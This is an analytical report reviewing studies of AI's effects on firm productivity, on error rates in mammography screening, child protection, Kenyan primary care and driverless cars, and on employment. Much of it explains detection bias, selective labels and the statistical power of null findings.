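*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, links a yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States to their financial statements for 2019 to 2024. Firms that said they used AI had 2.8% higher turnover per employee than similar firms that didn't.

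Productive firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so the researchers replaced each European firm's answer about AI use with a label based on American firms. They matched each European firm to the five most similar American firms in the same sector and size class, judged by investment per employee and whether the firm innovates, has issued shares or bonds, and has a formal system for monitoring performance. If most of the five used AI, the European firm counted as an adopter. With this label, the productivity gain is 4.1%, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 7.8%. With value added instead of turnover, the gain is 3.4% and only marginally significant.

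The estimated effect on employment is −1.2%, with a margin of error from about −3% to +1%, so the study finds no significant fall but can't exclude a small one. Average pay was 3.3% higher at firms labelled as adopters, which could be because workers share in the gains or because these firms employ more skilled people.

The American label may partly measure how well a firm is run, which is the bias it was meant to remove, and the researchers don't resolve this problem. An innovative firm with a good monitoring system is matched with American firms that are also innovative and well monitored, and those firms are more likely to use AI. Innovation and good monitoring can raise productivity without AI, and the regression doesn't control for either.

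The 4.1% productivity gap is also probably too large to come from AI alone. Aldasoro and colleagues put the adopter label directly into the regression, whereas an ordinary instrumental-variable calculation would divide the gap between labelled adopters and other firms by the difference in their actual AI use. If 40% of the European firms labelled as adopters really use AI and 25% of the others do, attributing the whole gap to AI would imply that AI raises productivity by 4.1 / 0.15 = 27%, which is hard to believe.

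Productivity gains from AI are about 4% at firms with 50 to 249 employees and 8% at larger firms. Estimates for firms with fewer than 50 employees are negative but indistinguishable from zero. The gain is also larger at firms that invest more in software and data or in training. The estimated effect of AI is 5.9 percentage points larger for each additional 1% of total assets that a firm spends on training. This is consistent with the idea that AI raises productivity only with complementary spending, although firms that train their staff may also be better managed in other ways.

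The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more equipment or software per worker, because employment didn't fall. But stable employment doesn't show that capital rose. The regression also compares firms that had similar total assets a year earlier, so the gain looks closer to a rise in total factor productivity.

### What executives think they gained

Baslandze and colleagues asked American executives how much AI had raised output per worker at their firms in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated a second figure:

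implied productivity gain = revenue change due to AI − employment change due to AI

If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain is 1.5%. The average implied gain was 0.6%, a third of the gain the executives perceived. It was about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing and construction. The 0.6% is called measured productivity, but it doesn't come from company accounts. The implied and perceived gains both come from the executives' own estimates, so the gap shows that their answers are inconsistent with each other, not that accounts contradict them.

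Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue takes time to reflect the gains. For example, a firm that answers customers faster this year may not win more of them until next year. Executives forecast an implied gain of 1.8% for 2026, the same as the gain they perceived in 2025. Better quality might never raise revenue if competitors improve as well. Another possible explanation is that executives who approved the spending tend to believe that it worked. Researchers could test these explanations by linking the executives' answers to each firm's later accounts.

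The survey also shows why AI spending is hard to find in the accounts. Small firms expected 64% of their 2026 AI spending to go on subscriptions, services and training, and large firms expected 55%. Firms generally record these as running costs, not capital. Baslandze and colleagues calculate that extra capital per worker explains only about 15% of the implied gain and count the rest as TFP. Their TFP figure therefore includes any return on training and other spending that the accounts don't record as investment.

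French managers report fewer gains. Genre and Parpais find that 31% of firms using generative AI had seen productivity gains by early 2026, and that 38% of firms saw a lack of uses as the main obstacle to using it more. In a survey of mid-sized French firms by the state investment bank Bpifrance, only 17% of users and 23% of regular users reported saving time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Generative AI adoption surges among French mid-sized companies* (2026).

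### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Firms | Kind of AI | Productivity result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues, plants | US manufacturing, 172 staff on average | Predictive and industrial AI, 2021 | TFP 1.3% lower per standard deviation |
| McElheran and colleagues, firms | US manufacturing, 344 staff on average | Predictive and industrial AI, 2012–17 | TFP 1.9% lower per standard deviation |
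| Aghion and colleagues | French firms, adopters with 108 staff on average | AI before generative tools, 2018–20 | Sales and staff both 5% higher |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU firms outside finance, at least 5 staff | AI and big data analytics, 2019–24 | Turnover per employee 4.1% higher |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US firms, median 118 staff | Any AI, 2025 | 0.6% implied gain, 1.8% perceived |

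The American manufacturing figures are per standard deviation of AI use, while the European one compares users with non-users. With 23% of plants using AI, the average user can be at most about 2.4 standard deviations above the average non-user, so a loss of 1.33% per standard deviation implies a loss of up to about 3% for users relative to non-users. The two results therefore differ in sign, with a loss of up to about 3% in American factories and a gain of about 4% in European firms.

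Firm size doesn't explain the difference between the American and European results. The average plant in the American sample has 172 employees, and European firms of that size are among those that gained. Sector may explain more, because a factory that adopts AI often has to change its machines and the flow of materials, while an accountancy firm mostly changes its software. However, the European sample also includes manufacturers.

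The two studies also define AI differently. The European survey asks about AI and big data analytics in one question, so a firm that only runs statistical forecasts of its sales counts as an adopter. McElheran and colleagues ask about predictive analytics separately. About 65% of their plants used predictive analytics, almost three times as many as used AI, and they detect no link between its use and TFP once they account for capital. The American study might therefore class many of the European adopters as non-users of AI.

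If the J-curve is real, outcomes should vary with time since adoption, and a study of listed companies partly tests this. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to find companies whose managers described using AI in two consecutive quarterly calls with investors. They matched 1,296 of these companies to similar ones whose managers never described using AI in these calls, and compared their published accounts. Before ChatGPT's release, revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched companies, while employment growth was similar. Afterwards, growth in revenue per employee was about 1.6 points higher at adopters, a marginally significant difference, and employment growth was 0.7 points lower.

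Rice and Guerrini interpret this as the J-curve starting to rise, with AI beginning to replace labour. But the period after ChatGPT includes both companies that had used AI for years and companies that had just bought chatbots, so the improvement could come from experience or from better technology. Managers may also talk about AI most when they are already planning to cut staff, which would lower employment growth and raise revenue per employee even if AI had no effect.

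## Can administrative records show whether AI raises or lowers error rates?

Administrative records can show whether AI changes error rates if they pick up mistakes in the same way with and without it. Few studies meet that condition. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, 12% fewer cancers surfaced between screenings when radiologists used AI, but the difference could be due to chance. In Colorado, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when social workers could see a computer-generated risk score, though the result was on the edge of statistical significance. In Kenyan clinics, AI advice improved clinicians' notes but did not measurably change patients' outcomes.

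### How a mistake gets into a record

Few records have a field for mistakes, so researchers infer them from later events. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour and records the scan as normal, the mistake comes to light only when the woman finds a lump a year later and a hospital records the diagnosis. Doctors call a cancer that surfaces between two screenings an interval cancer. A driver's mistake appears in insurance records if someone files a claim. If social workers decide not to visit a family and a child there is later hurt, the hospital records an injury. A benefit office learns that it wrongly refused someone when that person appeals and wins.

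These signals miss some errors and include events that were nobody's fault. About 30% of cancers in women who attend screening are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and some of them grow quickly after a truly clear mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If that share is typical, flawless reading by radiologists would prevent less than a third of interval cancers.

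### Fewer mistakes, more recorded mistakes

The records contain only the errors that someone detects:

recorded error rate = true error rate × chance of detection

Suppose a benefit office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the people wrongly refused appeal and win, so the office records 50 errors. It then starts using AI to check the evidence and explain each decision more clearly. Of the next 1,000 refusals, only 80 are wrong, but three-quarters of the people wrongly refused appeal and win because they can see what to contest. The office now records 60 errors, even though it made fewer.

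- Before AI: 10% × 50% = 5%
- With AI: 8% × 75% = 6%

The office's recorded errors rise by a fifth even though it makes a fifth fewer mistakes. The bias can also hide an increase in errors. If AI raises the true error rate to 12%, but its letters sound so authoritative that only 40% of the people affected appeal successfully, the recorded rate falls to 4.8%.

To avoid this bias, researchers need a signal that is equally likely to be detected with or without AI. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, come close, because a woman can notice a lump whether or not AI read her last mammogram.

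### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes a decision determines whether its own outcome enters the records. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the defendant may fail to appear or commit a crime, which would show that the decision was wrong. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out what would have happened. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of them reoffend or miss court. An algorithm recommends releasing a different 700, including 100 people whom the judges jailed. The records show how the other 600 behaved, but not how those 100 would have behaved if released. It is risky to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judges may have seen something in court that the files don't contain.

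Jon Kleinberg and co-authors partly got round this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail decisions in New York City, where judges vary in leniency and are assigned to cases almost at random. The researchers started with defendants released by lenient judges, because the records show how those defendants behaved. They had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's, then compared crime rates among the defendants each left free. In their simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people. The method can't be used to assess defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, and a simulation doesn't show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice.

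Medicine has the same problem. When researchers run AI on old mammograms, it flags some women whom radiologists had cleared and who were not examined further at the time. One remedy is to check which women were later diagnosed with cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from England's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. The AI had flagged 25% of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings. When the researchers ran it on new mammograms at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its threshold for flagging cases. An error rate measured on old records may therefore not hold once the system is in use.

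### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on AI and missed cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial funded by public bodies and charities. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, AI scored each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the risk, and marked suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's paper, reports that AI cut radiologists' reading by 44%, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 per 1,000 in the ordinary group.

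The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because finding more cancers doesn't show that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that is about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

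They also report sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, and here the difference is statistically significant, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The usual formula is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

which gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% for the AI group and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74% for the other. Judged by sensitivity, AI cut the share of missed cancers from 26% to under 20%.

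That overstates the improvement. The women were assigned at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but 7.95 per 1,000 women were diagnosed in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer surfaced afterwards as interval cancers. The other 1.2 were mostly cancers that would have appeared after the follow-up period or would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Dividing the AI group's interval cancers by the other group's total gives a missed share of 1.55 / 6.76 = 23%, compared with 26% without AI.

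The expert panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. It may be right, but screening would also find small tumours that had not spread if it were picking up slow-growing cancers. The next screening round offers a better test, because if AI had merely found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up among the same women in that round.

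### Screening in Germany and Denmark

Two studies of routine screening lack random assignment. One of them, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), analysed 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. The study, known as PRAIM, used software from the Berlin company Vara, and Vara staff are among its authors. The radiologists chose whether to read each mammogram with the AI software.

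The radiologists' choice of software skewed the comparison. The worklist showed which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and some radiologists read those with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the harder ones, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. As a result, 59% of mammograms in the AI group had the "normal" tag, compared with 53% in the control group, and more of the women with cancer ended up in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while they were still collecting data and changed their analysis, reweighting the mammograms so that the two groups matched on the AI's tag and on which radiologists had read them.

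| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, reweighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled for more tests, reweighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After reweighting, detection is 17.6% higher with AI, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 31%. The researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of AI and found a difference of under 1%, which supports this result. The recall figures are harder to trust, because reweighting turned a 16% increase into a small decrease. That change must come mainly from differences between the radiologists who used AI often and those who rarely did. The AI group had more of the easy mammograms, so correcting for the "normal" tags alone should have raised its recall rate further.

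The German records show one way AI corrected errors. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the AI strongly disagreed, the software showed an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were present in the 1,156 cases where they rejected the alert. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms the AI had tagged as normal.

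More than half of the extra cancers in the German study were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. With AI, screening found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. For invasive cancer the figures were 5.2 and 4.8, and that difference could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues say they need two to three years of follow-up to see whether interval cancers fall.

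Denmark's Capital Region switched its whole mammography screening programme to AI in November 2021, so *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compares about 61,000 screenings from before the switch with about 57,000 from after it. One co-author is a founder of the company that makes the AI. The share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. False positives, meaning recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer, fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to MedEd On The Go's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection in Danish Capital*.

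The years before AI were a poor baseline. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* (Vejborg, 2026), a presentation by the head of the programme, gives a recall rate of 2.5% for the screening round that ended in 2020, 3.1% for the year before AI and 2.5% with AI. Much of the fall in recalls may therefore be a return to normal. Women screened with AI had also generally waited longer since their last mammogram, which gives tumours more time to grow. But detection rose from 0.64% to 0.96% even among women who had all waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, so longer waits don't explain the whole increase in detection. Data on interval cancers were still to come in February 2026.

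### Child protection and hospital records

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) deals with both detection bias and selective labels by taking its outcomes from an agency that plays no part in the decision to investigate. In a large Colorado county, teams of social workers decide which reported families to investigate, and they investigate about 30% of reports. The county confirms abuse or neglect only in families that someone visits, so its files can't show what happened to the other children.

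The tool is a statistical model, far simpler than a chatbot, trained on about 500,000 past reports. It scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's history with the agency. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see the score for a randomly chosen group of households. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, and they were free to ignore it.

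Grimon and Mills linked 4,681 children to records from hospitals across the state. They started counting visits 30 days after each report, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor, which would make investigated children look less healthy. Over the rest of the trial, children in the control group averaged 0.166 injury admissions each. Children whose scores the teams could see averaged 0.034 fewer, or 21% fewer (p = 0.068). An index combining injuries with five other types of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

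This evidence is encouraging but fragile. All six types of visit decreased, but none of the decreases is individually significant at the 5% level. The researchers chose the six types in advance, but not the index that combines them. Counting each hospital visit in these categories once instead gives a 13% decrease (p = 0.100). The strongest result, a 60% decrease in the number of children in the worst 1% of the index, was not part of the original plan.

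Families seem unlikely to have become reluctant to seek care, which could also cause a drop in hospital visits. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in the total number of hospital visits, and no change when a fault had made the tool unavailable. The number of investigations didn't rise either. Teams with the score appear to have chosen different families, and their discussion notes suggest that they paid more attention to changes in a family's circumstances.

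The county's records would have given a less clear answer. New reports about the same children fell about 5%, which could be chance. Reports from the police fell 12.5% and reports from school staff rose 7.6%, but neither change is statistically significant. A report requires somebody to notice a problem and decide to pass it on, so the chance that a problem is reported depends on who is watching.

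### Better notes and similar recoveries in Kenya

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 39,849 visits from early 2025, after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff co-authored it and selected the doctors who judged the results.

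Those 108 doctors read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The published figures imply that, without AI, the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%. Such high rates suggest a strict standard, and the doctors often disagreed about how to apply it. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

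Rating written notes also invites detection bias. If a clinician asks about a patient's allergies but doesn't write down the answer, the rater marks an error. With AI Consult, a red signal prompts the clinician to fill in the gap, and the error disappears although the patient gets the same care. The largest fall in the study, 32%, was in errors of history-taking, where this bias is most likely. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed larger improvements in treatment than the doctors' ratings did, but they add little evidence of better care because the models may give higher ratings to the kind of note that another OpenAI model encourages.

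A second trial at the same clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers, and staff phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Kenyan family doctors then decided which cases counted as treatment failures, such as a return with the same symptoms, an emergency admission or a missed diagnosis. Neither the staff nor the doctors knew the group assignments.

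Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the study randomly assigned clinicians, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another it was 90 and 585. The raw percentages are misleading if some clinics treat sicker patients.

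Doctors again rated the notes better with AI. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. So the errors visible in the notes fell clearly, while treatment failures among patients in the same trial did not measurably change. However, Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they say that a modest benefit remains possible.

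They also estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, too many for staff to follow by phone. Penda records about 400,000 visits a year. If researchers could link those visits to hospital and death records, as Grimon and Mills did with child-protection reports, a few months of routine visits might be enough.

### Insurance claims against driverless cars

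Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses AI to replace the human driver's decisions altogether. Working with the insurer Swiss Re, it compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. According to company figures quoted by Human Progress, there were 9 property damage claims where 78 were expected (88% fewer) and 2 bodily injury claims where 26 were expected (92% fewer). Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86% and 90% compared with newer cars driven by people.

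The claim counts are small, but the gaps are too large to be chance. With 2 injury claims, the plausible range for the underlying number runs up to about 7, still 72% below the expected 26. Both claims were open when Waymo published the figures, and people can file a claim long after a crash, so the count may have risen since.

Detection bias probably raises Waymo's claim rate relative to that of human drivers. Two drivers who scrape each other's bumpers may settle in cash, whereas someone whose car is hit by a company's taxi has a strong reason to file a claim. But driverless cars also film their surroundings, and if the footage shows that the other driver was at fault, that driver may never make a claim that would have succeeded against a human driver.

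Police reports provide a check on the claims data that doesn't depend on who was to blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which Waymo researchers compared 7.1 million miles driven by the company's cars with human driving, adjusting for road type, vehicle type and under-reporting. The Waymo cars had 55% fewer crashes reported to the police and 80% fewer that caused an injury. The adjustment for under-reporting matters because American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, while many human drivers never tell the police about a minor one. The reductions are smaller than in the claims data partly because a crash in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind is counted but seldom leads to a claim against Waymo.

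### Benefits, taxes, courts and offices

Appeals reveal only some of a benefit office's mistakes. People who receive too much money don't appeal, so if AI leads an office to overpay more often, reversals may fall while errors rise. Tax audits also produce selective labels, because tax offices mostly audit returns that look suspicious. If AI becomes better at choosing those returns, auditors will find errors in a larger share of the returns they open, even if taxpayers make no more mistakes than before.

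Random checks avoid both problems. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns for research, and the US Department of Labor has states reinvestigate random samples of unemployment-benefit decisions, both payments and refusals. These checks could measure AI's effect on errors if the files recorded which decisions staff had made with its help. The checkers would have to work without the same AI, or they might overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

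Grimon and Mills point to a randomised trial of algorithmic advice in the courts that covered only one judge. Other studies compare defendants whose risk scores fall just above and just below a threshold. This works like a small experiment, because a one-point difference in the score is almost arbitrary, but it measures the effect only for people near the threshold, not for those with very low or very high scores.

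Office work produces fewer records of errors, because an accountant who spots a wrong figure before sending a report usually corrects it without recording the mistake. Firms do keep records of errors they fix later, such as refunds, credit notes and amended tax returns. Suppose an accountancy firm that normally amends 40 returns a year amends 60 in the year it adopts AI. The software may have introduced 20 new mistakes or uncovered 20 old ones. Researchers can tell these apart by dating each correction to the year of the original return rather than the year the error was found. They also have to give every return the same time for mistakes to surface, for example by counting only corrections made within 12 months. Otherwise the newest returns, which staff are most likely to have prepared with AI, will look the most accurate.

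## How large an effect could a finding of no effect conceal?

A finding of no effect rules out only effects outside its confidence interval, and many studies of AI and jobs have wide intervals. Estimates from American household surveys do not rule out that employers have turned every hour workers save with AI into job cuts. Estimates from Danish registers set tighter limits, but they cover only chatbots, up to December 2024.

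### The smallest effect a study can usually detect

If researchers repeated a study with new samples, the estimate would vary even though the true effect stayed the same. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if the interval excludes zero.

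Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. About half of all samples would then give a smaller estimate, so the study would miss the effect half the time. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, and for that the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

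Bloom (1995) set out this reasoning for a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and needs an estimate of just 1.65 standard errors for significance. Studies of AI and jobs need a two-sided test because AI could raise or lower employment. With some luck, a study can still find an effect smaller than its smallest detectable effect, since an estimate about 70% as large is already significant, according to MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*.

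In the ADP payroll data, the estimated gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so the study would usually detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 17.9 points, well above that. But if the true gap had been 5 points, they would have had less than a 30% chance of a significant result, and any significant estimate would have been at least 7.1 points, overstating the true gap by 40% or more.

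Adding controls for interest rates, remote work and education raises the standard error to 5.7 points and the smallest detectable gap to 16. The estimated gap falls to 8.0 points and is no longer statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a gap of 19 points to a lead of 3, so it includes both zero and the original estimate of 17.9.

The finding that experienced workers did not fall behind is also imprecise. The estimate for workers aged 35 to 40 is close to zero, but its interval includes a 6-point shortfall. The interval for each age group over 25 includes a 3-point shortfall, although pooling those groups would probably give a more precise estimate. A 3-point shortfall among all workers over 25 would mean more missing jobs than the 17.9-point gap among workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample.

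Some researchers defend a null result by calculating the study's power from the effect they estimated. This is misleading. The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* simulates 10,000 experiments that each had an 81% chance of detecting the true effect. Among those that missed it, power calculated this way averaged only 30%. The smallest detectable effect avoids this problem because it depends on the standard error, not on the estimate.

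### If every hour saved became a lost job

To judge whether an interval is wide, researchers need to know how large an effect to expect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, estimate the expected effect from the time workers say they save. American workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1% of their work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% by spring 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. They saved 1.4 to 2.2% of work hours, depending on the quarter. These figures come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who ask people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, and count non-users as saving nothing.

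If employers had converted all of that time into job cuts, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, they would employ about 2% fewer people. This assumes that customers buy no more when costs fall and that nobody uses the spare time for other work, although most Danish chatbot users said they did. Job losses could still be larger, because an employer may stop hiring if it expects AI to improve, and someone whom AI has already replaced can't report saving time at work.

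Most studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so Meng and Chen have to calculate how large a gap full conversion would create between the two groups. One comparison they re-estimate comes from the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and uses the Current Population Survey. The figures in the steps below are rounded.

1. Meng and Chen assume that the share of work time people spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure score. The score reflects which tasks people already do with Anthropic's Claude. On this assumption, workers in the exposed group spend about 13 percentage points more of their time using AI than the comparison group.
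2. In the time-use survey, each hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.
3. The exposed group therefore saves about 13 × 0.36 ≈ 4.6% more of its work time. Under full conversion, its employment would fall by about 4.6% relative to the comparison group.
4. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the exposed group actually grew about 1.3% more than in the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 5.0% less to 7.6% more.

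A 4.6% fall is inside that interval, so the survey doesn't rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen express the same result per hour of AI use. Dividing the largest fall in the interval, 5.0%, by the 13-point difference in AI time gives 0.39, so the data are compatible with employers cutting up to 0.39 hours of employment for every hour of AI use. Workers say they save 0.36 hours in that hour, which is the benchmark for full conversion.

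They repeat the exercise for a comparison by Chandar and for one based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. The last two columns of the table show their figures converted into percentages.

| Comparison | Estimate and 95% interval | Fall under full conversion | Smallest fall usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, exposed against less exposed jobs, 2022–26 | +1.3% (−5.0 to +7.6) | about 4.6% | about 9% |
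| Chandar, top against bottom quarter by exposure, 2022–25 | +0.6% (−4.9 to +6.3) | about 4% | about 8% |
| Employer survey, per standard deviation of exposure, 2022–25 | −0.7% (−2.2 to +0.8) | 1.2–1.4% | about 2% |

In both household-survey comparisons, the smallest fall that researchers would usually detect is about twice what full conversion would cause. The Budget Lab comparison would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting full conversion. The employer survey's standard error would have to be 51 to 64% smaller to rule out full conversion if its estimate stayed the same.

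These results are only weak evidence against job losses, but they aren't evidence for them. Exposed jobs grew slightly faster in both household-survey comparisons, so full conversion is near the edge of each interval, and a fall half as large fits the data better. The small difference between 0.39 and 0.36 shouldn't carry much weight. One version of the Budget Lab calculation, which removes an earlier trend, at first seemed to rule out full conversion, but it no longer did when Meng and Chen increased the number of simulated samples from 499 to almost 2 million.

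### What the benchmark assumes

The benchmark depends most on the assumption that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. When Meng and Chen compared 22 broad occupational groups, AI hours rose only about a quarter as steeply as this assumption implies, with a wide margin of error. If the same were true of individual occupations, the exposed group would spend only about 3 percentage points more of its time using AI, and full conversion would lower its relative employment by about 1%. Household surveys would almost never detect a fall that small. Proportional use is therefore a generous assumption, and the surveys may rule out even less than the 0.39 implies.

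The calculation also assumes that employers respond the same way in every occupation, that the two groups would have followed similar trends without AI, and that AI doesn't affect the comparison group. Meng and Chen disclose that they chose some of their rules, such as which occupations to include, after seeing results. The bound of 0.39 is close enough to 0.36 that another reasonable set of rules could move it below 0.36.

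Unemployment figures are even less informative. Meng and Chen assume that 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month, so almost everyone who lost a job in early 2023 would have left the unemployment count by 2024. AI could remove jobs steadily for years while adding few people to the count at any one time.

### Why millions of records may not be enough

The Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*. Brookings notes that this limits analysis of narrow age groups by exposure. Suppose a survey finds 1,000 young workers in each of two exposure groups, at each of two dates. Chance alone gives the change in the gap a standard error of about

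√(4 / 1,000) ≈ 6.3%

so the survey would usually detect only a change of about 18%. With 60,000 workers in each group, roughly the scale of the ADP data, the standard error would be 0.8% and the smallest detectable change about 2%.

The standard error in the ADP study is 3.6 points, more than four times as large, because exposure scores describe occupations rather than people, and the study has 608 occupations for this age group. Employment of nurses or telemarketers changes for many reasons unrelated to AI, and recording more nurses doesn't average those changes away. National registers have the same limit when researchers compare occupations, which is why the monthly Norwegian index has a standard error of about 2 points.

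A larger sample helps more when AI use differs between people in the same occupation. Among similar Danish workers, changes in earnings have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. A comparison of 100 chatbot users with 100 non-users would usually detect an effect on earnings only if it were at least about 12 points. With 10,000 people in each group, it would usually detect an effect of about 1.2 points.

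Even a very large register can give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose AI has no effect, but outdated occupation codes make employment in exposed jobs look 3% lower than it is. A survey with a standard error of 3% would typically give an interval from about −9% to +3%, which includes the true effect of zero. A register with a standard error of 0.5% would give an interval from about −4% to −2%, which excludes zero.

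The American Community Survey's sample is large enough to be informative, but its interval doesn't reflect a bias in the survey. In the comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the interval for young workers runs from a gap of 5.5 points to a lead of 1.1 points. Taken at face value, this null result rules out a national gap as large as the one in the ADP data for the same years. But counting respondents without the Census Bureau's revised weights moves the estimate by about one and a half standard errors.

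### What the Danish 2% excludes

The 2% bound in Humlum and Vestergaard's study applies to chatbot users' earnings and to total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots, in 11 occupations over the two years to December 2024.

The 2% limit for earnings is fairly tight. Danish users report saving about 3% of their work time. The study should have detected a proportional rise in their pay, but could not have ruled out a raise half that size.

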